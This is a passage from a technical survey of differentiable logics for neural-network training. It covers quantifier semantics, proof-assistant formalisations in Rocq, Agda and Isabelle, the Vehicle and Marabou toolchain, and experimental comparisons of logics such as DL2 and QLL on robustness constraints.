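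Averaging can give a true result even when some inputs fail. If two equally likely inputs have the values 0.8 and 4, $\forall^1$ gives 1.33, which counts as true although the first input fails. A larger $p$ makes this less likely but never rules it out. If a share $m$ of the inputs has the value 0.8 and the rest have extremely high values, $\forall^p$ is close to $0.8 \cdot m^{-1/p}$. To bring this below 1, $p$ must be at least 21 if 1% of the inputs fail, and at least 62 if one in a million does.

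DL2 would not have this problem. Its values are at most 0, and taking logarithms turns the quantifier into

$$[\![ \forall^p x.\ \varphi ]\!] = -\frac{1}{p} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-p\,[\![ \varphi(x) ]\!]}\right]$$

Values never exceed 0, so no input can make up for another's failure, and the result is 0 only if almost every input has the value 0. For two equally likely inputs with values −3 and −4, the formula with $p = 1$ gives −3.62. Its derivative is 0.27 with respect to the first value and 0.73 with respect to the second. Both inputs therefore contribute to training, and the worse one contributes more, whereas a minimum would pass a gradient only to the worse one.

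### Measure theory in Coq and Rocq

*Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq*, by Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, describes a project to formalise Capucci's quantifiers. The description is undated but preceded the 2026 paper. The 2024 development needed derivatives and limits, and this project also needs probability spaces, measurable functions and Lebesgue integrals, which are defined for far more functions than the integrals of school calculus. MathComp-Analysis already included all three.

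The team had to add or extend the following definitions, given here in ordinary mathematical notation:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{geometric mean:}\quad & \exp\left(\mathbb{E}[\ln f]\right) \\
\text{essential supremum:}\quad & \operatorname{ess\,sup} f = \inf\,\{\, r \;:\; \mathbb{P}(f > r) = 0 \,\} \\
\text{essential infimum:}\quad & \operatorname{ess\,inf} f = -\operatorname{ess\,sup}(-f)
\end{aligned}$$

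At $p = 0$ the usual formula would divide by 0, so the $p$-mean there is the geometric mean, the exponential of the average logarithm. The essential supremum of $f$ is the greatest lower bound of the numbers that $f$ exceeds only with probability 0, and the essential infimum of $f$ is minus the essential supremum of $-f$. The definition `Pmean` uses one of these three or the usual formula, depending on $p$.

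Infinite values account for much of the work. An older file in MathComp defines a similar norm and proves Hölder's inequality, but for functions whose values are real numbers. Capucci's truth values include infinity, so the inequality has to be generalised. One of its uses is to show that $p$-means never fall as $p$ rises. For $0 < r < s$, it implies

$$\mathbb{E}[f^r] \le \left(\mathbb{E}[f^s]\right)^{r/s}$$

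and taking the $r$-th root of both sides gives the result for positive exponents. While working on this, the team found a bug in the encoding of the power function.

The project description lists ten properties that the team was working to prove, including the law for implication derived above, the duality between the two quantifiers, and the limits as $p$ tends to plus or minus infinity. Some of the ten are too general as printed. One is that the mean over a subset of inputs is no larger than the mean over all of them. But with the values 1 and 4, the ordinary average is 2.5, while the average over the second input alone is 4. Another is that a larger function has a larger mean. This fails for negative values because the definition takes absolute values first, but it holds for truth values, which are never negative.

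A third property, that the mean changes continuously with $p$, fails for some unbounded functions. For $x$ uniform between 0 and 1, the function $1/(x(1 - \log x)^2)$ has mean 1 at $p = 1$ and an infinite mean for every larger $p$. Bounding the truth values away from 0 and infinity would exclude such cases. The team would need to add conditions of this kind to prove the theorems in a proof assistant.

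### What remains unproved

Marulanda-Giraldo and colleagues presented *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq* at a symposium in Zagreb in July 2025. The University of Southampton's catalogue lists it as an eleven-page extended abstract published that October, although the volume's copyright year is 2026. According to its summary, the team seeks to establish a rigorous semantics for quantifiers, the laws they satisfy, and soundness and completeness. The summary reports no finished theorem, so it does not support calling the soundness of quantified formulas machine-checked.

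The project is meant to extend the 2024 formalisation, but the language in the project description differs from it. Its formulas depend on a probability space, its truth values range from 0 to infinity, and its "or" is multiplication. By De Morgan's law, its "and" is also multiplication, except when one operand is 0 and the other is infinity. None of the six logics in LDL works this way, and the encoding that Affeldt and colleagues published in February 2026 still has no quantifiers. Combining the project's language with LDL would require adding variables and quantifiers to the LDL data type and giving each logic a rule for them, perhaps starting with the logarithmic form for DL2.

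Soundness and completeness also require a definition of which formulas follow from which. According to the project description, Gödel logic is the only one of several well-known fuzzy logics with a first-order extension that is both sound and complete, with the infimum and supremum as quantifiers. However, it is a poor basis for training because the minimum it uses has no derivative where the arguments are equal, and its implication is discontinuous.

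For $p$-means, Capucci tried to measure how far $\varphi$ entails $\psi$ by the value of "for all $x$, $\varphi(x)$ implies $\psi(x)$". This breaks the rule for chaining two deductions. For example, with $p = 1$ and two equally likely inputs, if the implications from $\varphi$ to $\psi$ and from $\psi$ to $\sigma$ both have the value 1 at the first input and 1/4 at the second, each entailment has degree 0.4. Chaining them should guarantee at least 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the entailment from $\varphi$ to $\sigma$. But the implication from $\varphi$ to $\sigma$ has the values 1 and 1/16, so the degree is only 2/17, or about 0.12. Capucci concluded that he had a syntax and a semantics but no convincing proof theory.

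In December 2025, Capucci still promised only a sketch of a semantics for a first-order version in the abstract of the talk *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic*. The May 2026 paper by Capucci and colleagues has a proof calculus, which Janis Bailitis has mechanised separately, and a theorem linking the calculus to the losses used in training, but the theorem covers only propositional specifications.

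## What the checked theorems mean for training tools

The theorems in Coq and Rocq concern formulas and their numerical values. Using a differentiable logic in practice also requires software that turns a written requirement into a loss, and a way to check whether the trained network meets the requirement. Vehicle, the specification language mentioned earlier, generates the loss and leaves the check to a network verifier.

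### One specification, compiled twice

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, demonstrate the tool on a simulated car that has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. A neural network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre of the road, $x$ and $x'$, and returns a change in sideways velocity. They prove in Agda that the car stays on the road, provided that the wind and the sensor errors stay within fixed limits and the network meets one requirement:

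$$|x| \le 3.25 \ \text{ and }\ |x'| \le 3.25 \ \Rightarrow\ |N(x, x') + 2x - x'| < 1.25$$

The user writes this requirement once, in metres, along with a rule that rescales the readings from the range −4 to 4 to the range the network expects, 0 to 1.

For training, the compiler uses the limits on the readings to determine which inputs the training software may try, and uses a differentiable logic to translate only the condition on the network into a loss. If $e = N(x, x') + 2x - x'$ and we ignore the difference between < and ≤, the DL2 penalty is $\max(e - 1.25, 0) + \max(-1.25 - e, 0)$, which is 0.75 when $e = 2$. Because the limits stay out of the loss, Vehicle avoids the product of tiny penalties that made the 2023 robustness loss useless.

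For verification, the compiler produces queries for Marabou, a program that either finds a network input satisfying a list of inequalities or proves that none exists. Marabou works with the rescaled readings $x_0$ and $x_1$, so Vehicle substitutes $x = 8x_0 - 4$ and $x' = 8x_1 - 4$. It then produces two queries that describe violations of the requirement. Both restrict $x_0$ and $x_1$ to the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. One adds the inequality $y + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \ge 5.25$ and the other adds $y + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \le 2.75$, where $y$ is the network's output. If neither query has a solution, the network meets the requirement.

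*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives the general algorithm, which also handles specifications with several networks. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, and Vehicle rejects specifications that are nonlinear or that mix "for all" and "there exists" in ways Marabou cannot handle.

Ślusarz and colleagues first implemented LDL as an extension of Vehicle. The 2025 conference version of the Vehicle paper lists five logics for training (DL2, Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager and product) but not the STL-style logic. Vehicle's grammar, as printed in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), includes "for all", which the Rocq encoding lacks, so a user can write the whole robustness requirement. The soundness theorems in Rocq cover only the part inside the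 quantifier.

### The 2023 experiment and random sampling

Ślusarz and colleagues used their extension to train a small two-layer network on MNIST. They compiled the robustness requirement into a loss for each logic and minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{DL}$$

with different weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the cross-entropy and the logic loss. They plotted accuracy and constraint satisfaction against the relative weight of the logic loss. The text gives no percentages, only the remark that these preliminary results are broadly consistent with earlier reports.

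The experiment shows that one specification can yield usable losses for several logics. It can't show which logic is best at producing robust networks, partly because Ślusarz and colleagues replaced the search for the worst input with random sampling. Suppose an output depends equally on all 784 pixels, each with weight $w$. The worst change within the box shifts every pixel by ε in the same direction and moves the output by $784\,\varepsilon w$. For a random point in the box, the change in output has a standard deviation of only about $16\,\varepsilon w$, because most of the shifts cancel. Even the largest change among a million random points would typically be about a tenth of the worst case.

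Flinkow and colleagues showed how misleading random points can be. They trained ordinary networks on MNIST and altered the test images by up to 0.2 per pixel. The correct class kept the highest score 94% of the time when the alterations were random, but when they searched deliberately, they found an alteration for every test image that changed the network's answer.

In the example application of their 2026 Rocq paper, Affeldt and colleagues again use the output half of the robustness requirement, for which the STL-style loss is $\|N(\mathbf{x}) - N(\mathbf{v})\|_\infty - \delta$. Their encoding accepts any function as the network, so theorems about this loss hold before, during and after training, and they don't show whether training will succeed. Affeldt and colleagues doubt that experiments can determine in a principled way which logic is suitable, but experiments can test whether the proved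 properties make a difference.

### Did the provable properties predict the results?

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, the first comparison by Flinkow's group, found that the weight of the logic loss is hard to tune and strongly affects the results. Any ranking at a single fixed weight is therefore doubtful, because the logics produce numbers of very different sizes. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later study by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan concluded that the size of the derivatives mattered more than properties such as shadow-lifting.

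In their May 2026 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues adjusted the weight automatically so that the gradient of the logic loss was half as long as that of the prediction loss. They compared the six logics with their own, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL). With larger values meaning truer, its conjunction for training is

$$a \wedge b = -\frac{1}{p} \log\left(e^{-pa} + e^{-pb}\right)$$

which approaches the minimum as $p$ grows. This is the conjunction that Capucci and colleagues use, written for the logarithms of their truth values, so it too is associative and shadow-lifting but not idempotent.

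The researchers trained small convolutional networks for 100 epochs each, using five random seeds per setting. During training, a gradient-based search looked for bad inputs near each example. They then ran Marabou through Vehicle on a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. Even with such small networks, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training. The researchers built the losses in their own PyTorch framework, so the results don't test Vehicle's loss compiler.

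The table gives the average percentage of images for which Marabou proved the requirement. The first two columns cover MNIST, the third clothing images, and the last two photographs of dice. The parameter is 5 for the STL-style logic and for QLL, and 2 for Yager's logic. A dash means Flinkow and colleagues report no result.

| Training | Correct class above a threshold | Correct class highest | Clothing and footwear kept apart | Never two opposite faces | Exactly one of each opposite pair |
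|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 2.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| DL2 | 24.2 | 10.4 | 31.0 | 13.5 | 3.2 |
| Gödel | – | 0.0 | – | 12.4 | 2.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | – | 0.0 | – | 12.4 | 5.9 |
| Yager | – | 0.0 | – | 11.8 | 3.4 |
| Product | – | 0.0 | – | 12.9 | 3.4 |
| STL-style | 93.4 | 0.0 | 25.8 | 73.5 | 10.6 |
| QLL | 93.4 | 46.0 | 87.2 | 69.7 | 14.7 |

QLL lowered accuracy somewhat, from 97.6% to 96.1% in the second column and from 87.4% to 85.2% in the third. The results also varied widely between runs (the 46.0% has a standard deviation of 23.2 points), and the dice test set has only 68 images. Flinkow and colleagues' results show a tie with the STL-style logic in the first column and no clear difference in the fourth, although they write that QLL did substantially better than every competitor on every constraint.

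The first column is the easiest to interpret because the requirement is a single comparison with no "and" or "or", so associativity, idempotence and shadow-lifting cannot affect the result. DL2 still does far worse than the other two logics. Its penalty is 0 wherever the comparison holds, so a search that starts from a good input gets no direction towards a bad one. In the STL-style logic and QLL, the value still varies where the comparison holds, and the search can follow it to the nearest violation.

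Product logic fits the theory less well. It is one of the two logics that Affeldt and colleagues find promising, yet it did no better than the fuzzy logics without shadow-lifting. One likely reason is that Flinkow and colleagues write "the correct class scores at least as high as class $i$" as an implication in the fuzzy logics. Such an implication has value 1 and slope 0 whenever it holds, and a better conjunction cannot change that.

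Flinkow and colleagues think the fuzzy logics' poor results confirm that shadow-lifting matters, but they concede that the range of truth values may be responsible instead. The second column gives little support to their reading, because the STL-style logic has shadow-lifting for conjuncts with equal values, yet Marabou could not prove the requirement for any of that logic's images.

The mathematics explains what happened in two cases. For the fourth column, the networks trained with Gödel's and Łukasiewicz's logics match the networks trained without logic in accuracy and verified share, to the last printed digit. Their logic losses apparently had no effect on the weights. For Gödel's logic, one would expect this from the flat negation of 2026, which Flinkow and colleagues also list.

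The other case concerns the value 0, which the definition of shadow-lifting excludes. A constraint that the correct class $c$ score at least as high as every class can include the trivial comparison of $c$ with itself. In the STL-style logic this comparison always has the value 0, so the conjunction is 0 whenever all the other comparisons hold. Flinkow and colleagues therefore had to remove the self-comparison.

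### Machine-checked losses in Agda and Isabelle

Daggitt and colleagues formalise in Agda how Vehicle translates specifications into losses and queries. They give a formal meaning to Vehicle's core language and to the target languages for training and verification, prove both translations sound, and prove that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense". Unlike the Rocq theorems, these proofs address the risk that a user trains for one property and verifies another. However, the compiler that people run is written in Haskell and could still differ from the Agda formalisation.

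Chevallier, Fleuriot and their colleagues in Edinburgh go further towards executable code. They define a loss and its derivative in the proof assistant Isabelle, prove both correct, and use Isabelle to generate OCaml code from the definitions. PyTorch then calls this code to compute the loss and its gradient. In their January 2025 paper, they used it to train a network that plans paths under requirements written in a temporal logic with discrete time steps.

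*GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) presented the latest version that August. This version covers full signal temporal logic, including measurements at irregular times. It needs no infinite quantifiers, because a signal contains only finitely many measurements. In the main example, a simulated medical robot has 50 seconds to collect medicine, spend five seconds at the patient's bedside and return to its dock without hitting the furniture. The optimiser started with a path of straight lines that ignored the obstacles, and after 500 steps it had a path that met the requirement. It adjusted the path directly, without a neural network.

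GradSTL replaces the minimum with

$$\min\nolimits_\gamma(a, b) = -\gamma \ln\left(e^{-a/\gamma} + e^{-b/\gamma}\right)$$

for a positive smoothing parameter $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1/p$, this is exactly the QLL conjunction. The Isabelle proof that the derivative of this function is correct therefore also applies to the formula that did best in the 2026 experiments.

The two main theorems about GradSTL apply under different conditions. The derivative theorem requires $\gamma > 0$. The soundness theorem concerns the limit as $\gamma$ tends to 0, where a positive value means that the requirement holds and a negative value means that it fails. Training takes place at some positive $\gamma$, where soundness can fail. With $\gamma = 0.2$, two false disjuncts with the value −0.1 have the disjunction

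$$-0.1 + 0.2 \ln 2 \approx 0.039$$

which counts as true. The soundness theorem for QLL has the same limitation, since it covers only $p = \infty$, while the networks in the table above used $p = 5$, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0.2$.

A single smooth minimum or maximum differs from the exact one by at most $\gamma \ln 2$, and each level of nesting adds at most that much error. If a GradSTL formula has $d$ levels of smooth operations, a value above $d\,\gamma \ln 2$ on a signal therefore guarantees that the signal meets the requirement. A small $\gamma$ keeps this threshold low but, as Chevallier and colleagues point out, creates numerical problems.

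### From a theorem to a trained network

Several steps lie between a checked theorem and a network that meets its specification:

| Step | What has a machine-checked guarantee | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the formula | Soundness in Rocq, for formulas without quantifiers | The formula expresses what they want |
| Compilation to a loss | Vehicle's translation in Agda; the temporal losses in Isabelle | The running software matches the proofs |
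| Arithmetic | Nothing | Rounding does not change the outcome |
| Optimisation | Nothing | The search finds bad inputs, and training removes them |
| Final network | The requirement itself, if a verifier succeeds | The verifier is correct |

The proofs about losses use exact real numbers, while training software uses floating-point numbers. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022), which describes an early version of the Isabelle work, states that the generated code should have the proved properties as long as the floating-point computations are well behaved. This condition fails, for example, when the smooth minimum is computed with $\gamma = 0.001$, $a = -1$ and $b = 0$. The formula then contains $e^{1000}$, which is too large for double-precision arithmetic, so a program that follows the formula literally returns $-\infty$, although the exact result is close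 to −1.

The optimiser is a larger gap, because a soundness theorem applies only to the value of a formula at one input. In DL2 and the STL-style logic, even a small positive loss shows that the requirement fails at that input. In a sound fuzzy logic, a value just below 1 doesn't settle whether the requirement holds. Capucci and colleagues object that theorems about a loss of exactly 0 are of little use because training never quite reaches 0. Their own theorem gives every loss a logical meaning, with $e^{-\text{loss}}$ as the degree to which the specification holds. A loss of 0.1 then corresponds to a degree of about 0.905, which is below the 1 that counts as true.

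A loss of 0 at every input that the software tried does not prove the requirement either, because the requirement also covers the inputs in between. For the single-comparison requirement on MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues searched the DL2-trained networks for violations using the DL2 loss and found none for any test image. Marabou then found violations for about 47% of the images it examined, proved the requirement for 24%, and ran out of time on the rest. For the requirement that the correct class score highest, the search based on Gödel's logic found no violation for 94.7% of images. When they repeated the search on the same networks with the QLL loss, that figure fell to 0.3%.

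Daggitt and colleagues therefore state that training with a differentiable logic does not guarantee that the network will meet its specification, and they call how to obtain such a guarantee an open problem. For now, the guarantee has to come from verifying the finished network, though verifiers have weaknesses too. *Vehicle* (2022), an early paper on the tool, warned that specifications use exact rational numbers while networks use floating-point arithmetic, and that some verifiers had been found unsound for similar reasons.

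In the car example, Agda relies on Vehicle's stored result that the network meets its requirement, without rechecking Marabou's answer. The stored result includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until they verify the new network. Daggitt and colleagues are exploring certificates that would let the proof assistant check the verifier's answer.
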